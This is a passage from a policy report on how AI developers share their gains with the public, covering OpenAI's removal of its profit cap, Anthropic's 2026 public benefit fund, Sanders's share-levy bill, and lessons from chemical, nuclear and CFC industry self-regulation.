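The table uses a hypothetical *C* of $370 billion, which puts the dividing line at $500 billion.

| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part with the cap | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $130 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $630 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.63 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

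In the last row, OpenAI has grown tenfold and the warrant is just about to become valuable. The Foundation would need to own almost 93 percent of the company to receive as much as it would have under the cap.

The real value of *C* is uncertain. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* cites an estimate of about $272 billion by the columnist Matt Levine. At that value, the dividing line would be about $368 billion, well below OpenAI's value at the recapitalization. But SoftBank's planned investment of $30 billion, with a fivefold cap, would have added $150 billion to *C* and raised the line to about $570 billion. If the caps also grew by 20 percent a year, the line would rise at the same rate.

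A company's value today is also an average over very different possible futures, and this affects the value of the cap more than that of the stake. Suppose OpenAI has a 90 percent chance of being worth $200 billion and a 10 percent chance of being worth $3.2 trillion. Its average value is $500 billion, at which the table shows the cap and the stake tied. The 26 percent stake is worth $130 billion on average, but the cap is worth $283 billion, because it gives the nonprofit a 10 percent chance of receiving $2.83 trillion. In the more likely case, however, the nonprofit would get $52 billion from the stake and nothing from the cap.

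### Was it a good exchange for the public?

OpenAI's defense of the new arrangement rests partly on those nine cases. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, writes that the nonprofit now has a path to major resources "before AGI arrives". The Foundation announced that it would initially commit $25 billion to health research and to protecting society against AI risks, but it set no deadline. People who could benefit from that work in the 2020s might reasonably prefer it to a claim on profits that may never exist.

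The critics care more about the tenth case. Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely, who used the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions about the value of AGI to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. Under the old caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1 percent of that and the nonprofit the overwhelming majority. With their October 2025 stakes, Microsoft would get about $8.3 trillion and the Foundation $8 trillion, ignoring the warrant and any new shares. The cap existed for extreme scenarios like this one. If AI did replace most paid work, the public would need a share of the profits far more than it does now.

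OpenAI's owners could reply that the company would have been less valuable with the cap. That is possible, but in the example, removing the cap would have to more than double the company's value for the nonprofit to do as well. A capped OpenAI worth $1 trillion would give the nonprofit $630 billion, and a 26 percent stake is worth that much only if the company is worth about $2.4 trillion.

There is also evidence that the owners simply wanted more of the profits. According to an opinion article in Advisor Perspectives (2025), early investors such as Khosla Ventures and Peter Thiel stood to gain more from removing the cap than SoftBank, which invested at a much higher valuation. The early investors had put in their money years before, so removing their caps brought in no new capital directly. In principle, OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors and kept the old caps for everyone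 else.

Keeping the cap for earlier investors while offering new ones uncapped shares might have been hard to negotiate. New investors wanted a simpler company, and OpenAI was discussing the details with Microsoft, which could have insisted on the same terms. Still, competition for new capital better explains why OpenAI offered SoftBank uncapped shares than why it lifted the cap for investors who had already agreed to one.

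### What the attorneys general required

American states supervise charities, and Delaware's attorney general represents the people whom a Delaware nonprofit is supposed to help. In OpenAI's case, those people are all of humanity. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object to the recapitalization on conditions that include the following:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
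- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board, and a second Foundation director must leave that board within a year.
- The company gives the Foundation reasonable access to its models, research and staff free of charge.

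The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires annual public reports on progress towards the mission and 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control.

Most of these terms protect safety and the Foundation's control, and they are much less specific about sharing gains. California relied on OpenAI's assurance that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. Delaware's attorney general hired the investment bank Moelis to help analyze it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Neither state's document puts a value on the profits above the caps, so outsiders cannot use them to check whether 26 percent was adequate compensation.

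The final restructuring was stricter on safety than OpenAI's original proposal. In December 2024, OpenAI planned for the company to run the business while the nonprofit concentrated on charitable projects. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, acknowledges substantial improvements since then and notes that OpenAI risks legal action if it weakens them. The restructuring reduced the public's claim on very large profits but gave the public firmer legal protection on safety. Competition may explain the reduced claim on profits, but the safety protection came from state officials.

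The rule on safety decisions does not remove competitive pressure. A director who must consider only the mission can still justify releasing a model by arguing that humanity would be worse off if a less careful rival won. However, the California agreement requires the company to publish OpenAI's Charter, which promises to help a safety-conscious rival. This may be why the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in 2026.

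Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that the nonprofit has ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The overlap between the boards supports his view, since every Foundation director except Kolter also served on the company's board at the recapitalization. The Foundation's board can also decide to give up the special shares that carry its control, although it would have to warn California first.

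### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued OpenAI in 2024 over its turn towards profit. He sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. In January 2026, a federal judge in California allowed the case to go to trial, although she considered the evidence unclear, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

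On May 18, 2026, a nine-person jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years to sue for unjust enrichment. Under the instructions on the verdict form, the jury stopped there and did not consider whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. The judge adopted the verdict two days later.

Musk said he would appeal and asked the judge for an early final judgment so that he could. When Mondaq reviewed the case, some time after mid-August, she had not granted the request and he had not appealed. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) describes the case as closed, but that seems to apply only to its first phase. In July, the judge appointed a mediator for the remaining claims, according to MLex (2026). A separate competition lawsuit by Musk's companies,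 over the use of ChatGPT on iPhones, is due for trial in Texas in March 2027.

One of the remaining California claims bears on why the cap ended. Musk and xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted OpenAI's investors from funding its competitors. If so, investors who accepted a cap also gave up the chance to earn uncapped returns from a rival, which would have made the cap more expensive for them. The judge has expressed doubts about the competition claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for fuller arguments before ruling.

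OpenAI's lawyer called Musk's lawsuit an attempt to "sabotage a competitor". Musk's commercial interest is obvious, but it also gave him a reason to spend years and a lot of money trying to enforce a public promise. The public, which stood to benefit from the cap, had to rely on the attorneys general.

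## Offers of company shares to the public in 2026

In an April 2026 policy paper, about six months after it removed its profit cap, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and pay the returns to American citizens. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take half of the stock of large AI companies. In October, Anthropic announced that it would put 5 percent of its shares into a fund of its own. Unlike the Windfall Clause, these plans would give the public something of value even if AI never produced enormous profits.

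### Who gives the shares and who controls them

OpenAI offered to donate between 1 and 5 percent of its equity to the federal government to start the fund, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, summarizing reporting by the Financial Times. Altman and White House officials had discussed a government stake for more than a year but had not agreed on final terms by early July. Altman also suggested that Anthropic, Meta and Google give shares, according to the British magazine Prospect. It is unclear whether OpenAI would go ahead if they refused.

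Sanders's bill would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, on companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The government would receive a 50 percent stake, with voting rights and board seats that it could use to block corporate decisions. Sanders argues that the public deserves a share because AI depends on the creative work of the whole society.

Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent of the company's shares to its fund for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which is a limited liability company. It chose this form over a nonprofit so that the fund could both donate to charities and pay people directly. Anthropic gave workers harmed by AI as an example of people the fund might help. It ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

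| | OpenAI's proposal | Anthropic's fund | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives | OpenAI, and perhaps its main American rivals | Anthropic | Large AI companies |
| Share of the company | 1–5% | 5%, with possible additions of 2% | 50% |
| Who controls the shares | A government-backed fund | Anthropic | The federal government |
| What is undecided | The size, the terms and whether rivals join | The fund's governance, the baseline, any ceiling, and who gets money and when | Whether Congress will pass it |
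| Does it depend on rivals? | Unclear | No | No, the law would bind them all |

### Anthropic's vote and its control of the fund

Anthropic's stockholders still had to approve the fund after the company completed its listing, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares*. Anthropic (2026) announced that the listing closed on November 20, but no vote result appears to have been published by the end of November.

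The founders can probably approve the fund by themselves because a company owned by the seven of them holds 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The board decides whether to add more shares later, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic chooses most of the board's members. That makes later additions somewhat more likely than if investors chose the whole board, but it does not guarantee them.

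The public benefits from the shares in the fund only when the fund gives them away, or sells them and spends the money. Anthropic owns the fund, so it still indirectly owns the shares. The company had not published a timetable for distributing money, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*.

A nonprofit foundation would have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year and file public tax returns. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, says in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that with Anthropic's structure, "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary". She also warns that charities tend to change their programs to suit large donors, and that it may be hard to identify which workers AI has harmed. Anthropic has promised to publish more about the fund's governance and to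 report on its public-benefit work.

### What 5 percent is worth and who pays

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, which made 5 percent of the company worth about $48 billion. The November listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion including stock options and restricted stock, or $1.1 trillion without them, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). At those values, 5 percent is worth $75 billion or $55 billion.

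If Anthropic issues new shares for the fund and the fund gives them away, every shareholder's stake shrinks by the same proportion. Someone who owned 1 percent of the company would then own 0.95 percent. The founders own about a tenth of Anthropic, so other shareholders, including employees and investors who bought shares in the listing, would bear roughly nine-tenths of the cost. The founders' pledge to donate 80 percent of their own holdings is therefore stronger evidence that they are willing to give up returns than the fund is.

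Anthropic says the fund, the founders' pledge and a program that matches employees' donations together dedicate roughly 20 percent of its shares to public purposes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The seven founders held about 1.70 billion shares in September, based on the holdings listed in the Financial Express article *Anthropic-IPO*, and Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* gives the company's total as 16.9 billion. The founders' pledge of 80 percent of their holdings therefore comes to 1.36 billion shares, or about 8 percent of the company.

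| Source | Share of Anthropic | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 5% | All shareholders |
| Founders' pledge | About 8% | The founders |
| Employees' donations and the company's matching gifts | About 7%, by subtraction | Employees for their own gifts, all shareholders for the matching ones |
| Total | Roughly 20% | |

Under the matching program, an employee who donates a share to charity can have the company donate another. This one-for-one rate applies to people who received job offers on or after May 17, 2024. The company gave about 28 million shares, worth $2 billion, to match employees' August 2026 donations. That is less than 0.2 percent of Anthropic, so most of the 7 percent must come from other donations or from pledges not yet carried out.

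OpenAI's proposal could shift wealth from a charity meant to benefit all of humanity to a fund for Americans. If OpenAI created new shares for the government, it would dilute the stake of the OpenAI Foundation, which held 26 percent of the company after the 2025 restructuring. A 5 percent gift would reduce that stake to 24.7 percent, so about a quarter of the gift would come from the foundation.

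The smaller offers would do little to replace lost wages. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, 5 percent of both companies would be worth $125 billion, or about 1 percent of the nearly $12 trillion American workers earned in 2024. Sanders's 50 percent would be worth $1.25 trillion, about a tenth of one year's wages. Either stake could grow with the companies, or lose most of its value if investors have overestimated AI.

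### What happens if Anthropic keeps growing

Anthropic has not explained how it will count each 50 percent rise, and the method could matter more than the initial 5 percent. Suppose the baseline is $1.5 trillion and the company grows to $4.5 trillion. If each step is half the baseline, or $750 billion, Anthropic passes four steps and the fund could receive another 8 percent, for a total of 13 percent. If each step is 50 percent above the last, the thresholds are $2.25 trillion and $3.375 trillion, and the total is only 9 percent, a difference worth $180 billion.

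Like the Windfall Clause, this rising share takes more from a very successful company. In Gan's model, this kind of sharing slows the race if every developer joins in. But Anthropic's board can decline to add anything, and investors do not know the baseline or whether there is a ceiling, so they have little reason to expect a much smaller reward for winning.

### Did investors and employees object?

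Anthropic's listing is a useful test of whether a developer loses capital by promising to share its gains, because the company had announced its fund for that purpose a month earlier. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available. They paid $83 a share, above the original range of $70 to $78.

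Demand might have been even stronger without the fund. The listing price was about 2.5 percent below the $85.10 at which a private market had valued the shares on October 9, nine days before the announcement. But the fund may not explain that difference, because technology shares fell shortly before the listing and the two markets had different buyers. Even if investors lowered their valuation by the full 5 percent, the price would have been only about $4 higher without the gift, too small a difference to separate from other influences on the price.

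The listing shows that a company can make a promise of this size and still raise a record sum. It is weaker evidence about larger promises. OpenAI's investors objected to a cap that could have taken almost all of the company's value in the most profitable scenarios, whereas a 5 percent gift always leaves shareholders with 95 percent.

There is also little sign that employees resent sharing. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the matching program, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). But they choose how much to donate, so their participation does not show how they would react to a large compulsory cut to their stakes.

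### Are rivals competing for public approval?

The offers, worth billions of dollars, came while OpenAI and Anthropic were competing closely for customers and investors, which suggests that competition does not always make owners less willing to share. One explanation is that the companies were also competing for public approval. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, links Anthropic's announcement to increasingly negative reactions to AI and the approaching listing. Critics cited by Boston 25 News accuse AI companies of using donations to win goodwill.

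Musk's response is the clearest example of one rival trying to outdo another. After Anthropic announced its fund, he recommended "giving the shares directly to the public". He then pledged to give one of his shares in SpaceX, which owns xAI, to every American child in 2027. Trump praised the pledge, which would be worth about $10.5 billion. The shares would be Musk's own, so the gift would not dilute SpaceX's other shareholders. It is also not an offer by xAI to share its profits.

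Anthropic also contrasted its fund with other companies' growing awards of shares to executives, writing that it was "instead directing that equity to the public benefit", according to Qazinform's *Anthropic pledges shares for public good*.

Competition for approval has not led every leading developer to offer shares to the public. Neither Google nor Meta appears to have made a comparable offer. Both were worth at least $1 trillion, so 5 percent of either would be worth at least $50 billion. One possible reason is that most of that value comes from businesses other than AI, such as advertising, so their shareholders could think they would be giving up more than their gains from AI.

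The planned listings explain the timing better for Anthropic than for OpenAI. OpenAI's talks with the White House began by mid-2025, and it does not plan to list before 2027. Anthropic announced its fund eight days before it publicly filed its prospectus. That was a good time to impress the public, but the company had reason to announce the fund then even if it did not care about publicity, because buyers needed to know about a plan that would dilute their shares.

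### Buying protection or keeping earlier promises

A gift of shares can also be an investment in political protection. Prospect argues that 5 percent could be a bargain for Altman if it prevented regulation that would slow OpenAI down or encouraged the government to ban Chinese competitors. OpenAI's owners would break even if the gift raised the company's value by about 5.3 percent, or if it lowered the chance of a 50 percent levy like Sanders's by about 10.5 percentage points.

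This explanation fits OpenAI's proposal better than Anthropic's fund, because OpenAI would give shares to the body that regulates it. The Trump administration had already taken stakes in companies such as Intel and IBM, and Trump had described a plan in which the public becomes a "partner" in AI companies, so offering shares was a plausible way to please him. This does not prove that OpenAI made the proposal for that reason. It could also believe, as its policy paper argues, that citizens who own no stocks should benefit from AI.

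Anthropic had more reason to buy protection, since it had quarreled with the White House over AI safety. Yet in July it was reportedly not part of the talks about donating shares to the government, and in October it kept control of its fund. It also donated to Public First Action, a group that supports transparency rules and targeted regulation of AI. Anthropic said that effective rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. A company that wanted only to avoid regulation would be unlikely to fund such a group, although Anthropic could still hope that voluntary giving would make a large levy less popular.

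On the figures above, two earlier commitments account for about 15 percentage points of Anthropic's stated 20 percent. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the founders had already pledged 80 percent of their wealth, and the matching program also predates the fund. The October announcement therefore added much less than the full 20 percent, but the earlier promises are harder to explain as a response to Sanders or to the listing.

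Amodei has also supported sharing AI's gains through law. In June, he suggested that taxes on AI companies could one day fund a universal basic income, according to a news summary on Feedbagel. Such a tax would also apply to Anthropic's rivals, so whether Anthropic backs a particular rate when Congress considers one would be a good test of its willingness to share.

OpenAI may have asked its rivals to give shares as well because it wants to share its gains without falling behind, or because it wants them to join it in paying for political favor. Its motive would be easier to tell if a law required every developer to give 5 percent and did nothing else for them. An owner seeking political favor would lose interest in that law, while one held back only by competition would still support it.

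### A government that owns what it regulates

A government that owned shares in AI companies would gain when their value rose, so it would have a reason to avoid safety rules that lowered that value. Prospect compares this with Norway, whose oil revenues built a fund worth more than $2 trillion. Despite its environmental ambitions, Norway still issues licenses for oil and gas projects in the Arctic.

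Governments already have this conflict to some extent because they tax profits. The American federal government takes 21 cents of each dollar of a company's taxable profit. If it also owned 5 percent of the company, it would have a claim on about 4 cents of the remaining 79. A 50 percent stake would add almost 40 cents, so Sanders's bill would create a much stronger financial conflict.

Even a small stake could matter more than this calculation suggests. Companies that lose money pay little or no tax on profits, but their shares can still be very valuable. Payments to citizens would also make the government's interest visible to voters, who might oppose a safety rule that reduced their next payment. Giving the fund's managers no role in regulation would help with the conflict of interest created by owning the shares, but not with opposition from voters.

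Sanders's plan has one possible advantage for safety. A government that owned half of every leading developer would gain nothing when one took business from another, so it would have less reason than any single company to want a race between them. It could use its votes to slow all of them at once, without an agreement between them that might break competition law. A fund that held 5 percent of the shares and had no power to block decisions could not do that. But a government worried about China could also use its control to speed them up.

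The tax might not discourage new investment much, because later investors would pay less for their shares and the existing owners would bear most of the cost. That depends on investors believing that the tax will happen only once. If they expected another, they would demand cheaper shares or invest in companies not subject to it, including foreign ones, much as businesses respond to differences in tax rates between countries.

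Economists have warned that an American wealth fund would have to borrow, because the government already runs a deficit. This is a good objection to buying shares, but it does not apply to shares that companies donate or hand over as a tax. The public could not lose money on these free shares even if AI companies failed, though it could be worse off if it accepted weaker safety rules in return.

Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, an American research group, objects to leaving the choice to companies. She argues that AI wealth already belongs to the public that helped create it, and that without tax reform and better regulation, nothing guarantees that a public benefit corporation will act in the public's interest. Her objection applies most strongly to Anthropic's fund, because the company can decide who benefits and how quickly. It applies less to the founders' willingness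 to give, which could be genuine even if the public should have a legal right to the money.

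## Chemical makers, nuclear plants and the CFC phase-out

AI developers have mostly just offered to share costs, but companies in some older industries have shared them for decades. American chemical makers adopted a common safety code after the Bhopal disaster, and nuclear utilities began inspecting one another after the accident at Three Mile Island. Makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, came to support a treaty that limited their own product. In each case, the outcome depended heavily on what a company lost by not doing its part and on who could find out that it hadn't.

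### The chemical industry's code

In 1984, a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of favorable opinions of the American chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies. A careful company therefore suffered for its rivals' carelessness, so it had a selfish reason to want them to improve.

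The industry responded with Responsible Care, a code that began in Canada in 1985 and that the main American trade association later made a condition of membership. It contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. For example, members had to keep reducing their waste, but each company decided by how much and could comply by using less office paper.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but had never done so. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A company that did nothing to follow the code lost very little, and outsiders could not easily tell that it had done nothing. It could even gain, because membership made it look as responsible as the other members.

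### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox compared the program's members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using emissions reports that American factories must file with the government. Their data cover 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of these companies were members in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

The researchers weighted chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given part of the industry would normally emit, and measured how far each facility was above or below that level.

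Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the program began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. Members got cleaner, as the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but there was no sign that the code helped. The rest of the industry began cutting emissions faster after 1990, while members improved no faster than before.

Members may not have improved more slowly than other companies. King and Lenox found no significant effect when they compared each company's own record before and after it joined or left, though few companies did either after 1990, so this test had little data. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than others, which would make them look dirtier.

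Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the problem that companies choose whether to join the program. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains their method with the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey may make the whole company more likely to join, but it gives Dow no direct reason to clean up a plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant's emissions then differ from those of similar plants, the program is the likely cause. The method fails if Dow learns something in New Jersey that makes it cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana.

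By one estimate, based on data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. Pollution in the sample was falling by 4 percent a year, so the estimated increase was equal to almost four years of decline. One explanation is that companies joined to escape outside pressure and then put less effort into cutting pollution.

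### Accidents, and what outside certification changed

However, members appear to have had fewer accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that the program prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 percent, or about 1.3 accidents per 100 plants instead of 4.3. Matching members with similar non-members gives a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

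The larger figure depends on the assumption that pressure from pollution regulators made companies more likely to join but did not otherwise make their plants safer. That assumption is debatable, since a plant that handles chemicals more carefully to avoid pollution might also have fewer explosions. But even the smaller figure implies savings of an estimated $180 million a year.

It makes sense that the code worked better against accidents than against pollution. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and stops production, so the company has good reason to use other members' advice on preventing one. The harm from routine emissions falls mostly on the neighbors. An industry can therefore achieve something just by sharing knowledge, provided each company wants the result for itself.

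From 2005, the trade association required its members to hire independent auditors. This made no measurable difference, although it seemed to fix the code's main weakness. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' and non-members' emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no clear effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Both studies could have missed a small benefit.

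A 2013 draft of the emissions study, by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, suggests two reasons. First, auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but did not require any particular level of emissions. Second, government rules covered only 13 percent of the program's original activities in 1988 but 75 percent by 2002, so by the time audits began, the law required every chemical company to do most of what members had promised to do voluntarily.

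### How nuclear plants inspect one another

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, another accident anywhere could have turned the public against every American nuclear plant. That December, the American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes the surprising success of this arrangement. The industry's leaders came to see themselves as hostages of each other, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

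The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. At that time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. A team of about 20 people studied the site's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks there watching how staff worked, including how operators handled simulated emergencies.

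About a third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They knew what a well-run plant looked like and could take good ideas back to their own companies. INPO also matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people as skilled as those they inspected. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, a little under $1 million for each reactor.

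Each site received a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and showed them every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A plant that got a 5 had to shut down, but none had received one since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants that got a 1.

Utilities faced financial penalties as well as embarrassment. They jointly owned a company that insured their plants against damage and lost production. Its staff could see the grades, and it charged well-run sites less. No utility ever left INPO. A utility that left would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably have risked losing its cover.

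The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, backed INPO's work. INPO met NRC officials four times a year and told them if it found serious problems at a plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff who slept on duty. When management did too little, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO then condemned the utility's plan to reopen the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs.

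A careless utility therefore had a lot to lose, and competent people were likely to find out that it was careless. INPO kept its grades secret from the public so that plant staff would speak freely. In 1985, a review commissioned by the industry recommended publicly naming the best and worst plants. The industry accepted all of the review's recommendations except this one.

Emergency shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation fell sharply over the following decades. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much. Every utility joined at about the same time, so, unlike with chemical companies, there are no American non-members to compare them with. The NRC also became stricter, and operators gained experience.

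### What happened when nuclear plants had to compete

The comparison with AI has a serious weakness, because most of the utilities did not compete for customers when they founded INPO. Each served its own territory at prices set by state regulators, who usually allowed it to pass the cost of safety on to customers. A utility lost no business by lending its best engineer to a struggling neighbor. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, also point out that the nuclear industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry and a regulator that could punish those that cheated.

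Electricity markets later became more competitive in much of the United States. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's roughly 100 reactors to independent companies, which sold their power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

Catherine Hausman tested this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014). She compared the change in safety at reactors that changed hands with the change over the same period at those that stayed with regulated utilities, which removes the effect of anything that made all reactors safer, such as better technology. Her measures included unplanned shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation.

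Hausman found no evidence that safety worsened after the sales, and on some measures it improved. The reactors also produced considerably more electricity. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that deregulation and the consolidation that came with it raised reactors' operating performance by about 10 percent.

The new owners had a strong reason to prevent emergency shutdowns. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells its power at $50 per megawatt-hour takes in $1.2 million a day, and a shutdown stops that income at once. Good maintenance prevents shutdowns, so it pays for itself. Competition rewarded this kind of safety, much as it can encourage AI developers to prevent mistakes that their customers notice.

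It is harder to tell whether competition affected the risk of a meltdown, because meltdowns are too rare to compare rates. Owners also have less incentive to prevent one, since American law limits what they must pay to people outside the plant. INPO and the NRC kept inspecting the reactors after the sales, so Hausman's results suggest that competition need not erode safety where inspection is strong. They cannot show what would have happened without those inspections. A power company also gains nothing by being the first to generate a particular megawatt-hour, whereas an AI developer may gain a lot by being the first to release a model.

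### Why DuPont changed sides

CFCs were cheap, stable gases used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, disputed the evidence and opposed limits. In 1975, it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making the gases if reputable evidence showed they harmed health by depleting ozone.

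The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but many other countries did not. American producers lost much of their market while foreign rivals kept theirs. DuPont looked for substitutes in the late 1970s, then largely stopped when further regulation seemed less likely. The substitutes would cost more to make than CFCs, and few customers would buy them while CFCs were still on sale for less.

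In 1986, DuPont announced that it would support international limits on CFCs. Scientists had discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica the year before, and the company faced possible new American rules that would not apply to its competitors abroad. An international limit would restrict every major producer and create a market for substitutes, which DuPont was well placed to supply because of its size and earlier research.

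In September 1987, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialized countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998. Six months later, three senators asked DuPont to honor its 1975 promise, and it refused. Within weeks, a large scientific review found that ozone was already declining over populated regions, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

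DuPont's decision to support the phase-out is weak evidence that it was willing to sacrifice profits. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, and it expected to profit from their replacements. Limits on production also raise the price of what can still be sold, so producers can earn more while selling less. Congress responded with a tax on ozone-depleting chemicals from 1990, which took some of that gain for the public. Some critics suspect that AI developers would profit from a joint slowdown in a similar way, and a tax could also take some of that gain for the public.

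### How the treaty made staying out expensive

A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol could have used cheap CFCs and attracted factories from countries that had joined. The treaty's trade rules removed much of this advantage. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later had to stop exporting CFCs to them. Members also restricted imports from non-members of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

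The penalty for staying out grew as more countries joined. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country saves $30 million a year by staying out but loses $1 million in trade profits for each country that joins. It is better off outside when there are 20 members, because it loses only $20 million, but better off joining when there are 40 and the loss reaches $40 million. Once it joins, staying out becomes more expensive for the remaining countries. In terms of the simple game at the start of the report, the trade rules turned a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game.

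The Protocol could take effect only once countries responsible for two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so the first to join did not have to act alone. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them do it. Every country eventually joined.

Cheating was also fairly easy to detect. A few large factories made most CFCs, and governments had to report how much their countries produced, imported and exported. Scientists can also measure the gases in the air. In 2018, they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen unexpectedly, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery became public.

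### Which conditions AI developers share

The table compares the three arrangements with the position of frontier developers in late 2026.

| Condition | Chemical code | Nuclear inspections | CFC treaty | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies share the blame for one another's failures | Yes | Yes | Yes, since all sold the same gases | Yes, according to Anthropic |
| Competent people can check | Not before 2005, and then mainly management systems | Yes, every two years | Yes, through trade records and air samples | Partly, since developers limit what evaluators see |
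| Defecting is expensive | No | Yes | Yes | Not under any joint agreement |
| One rule binds every rival | No, though laws later covered most of the code | Yes, within the United States | Yes | No |
| Companies compete for customers | Yes | Hardly at all at first | Yes | Yes |

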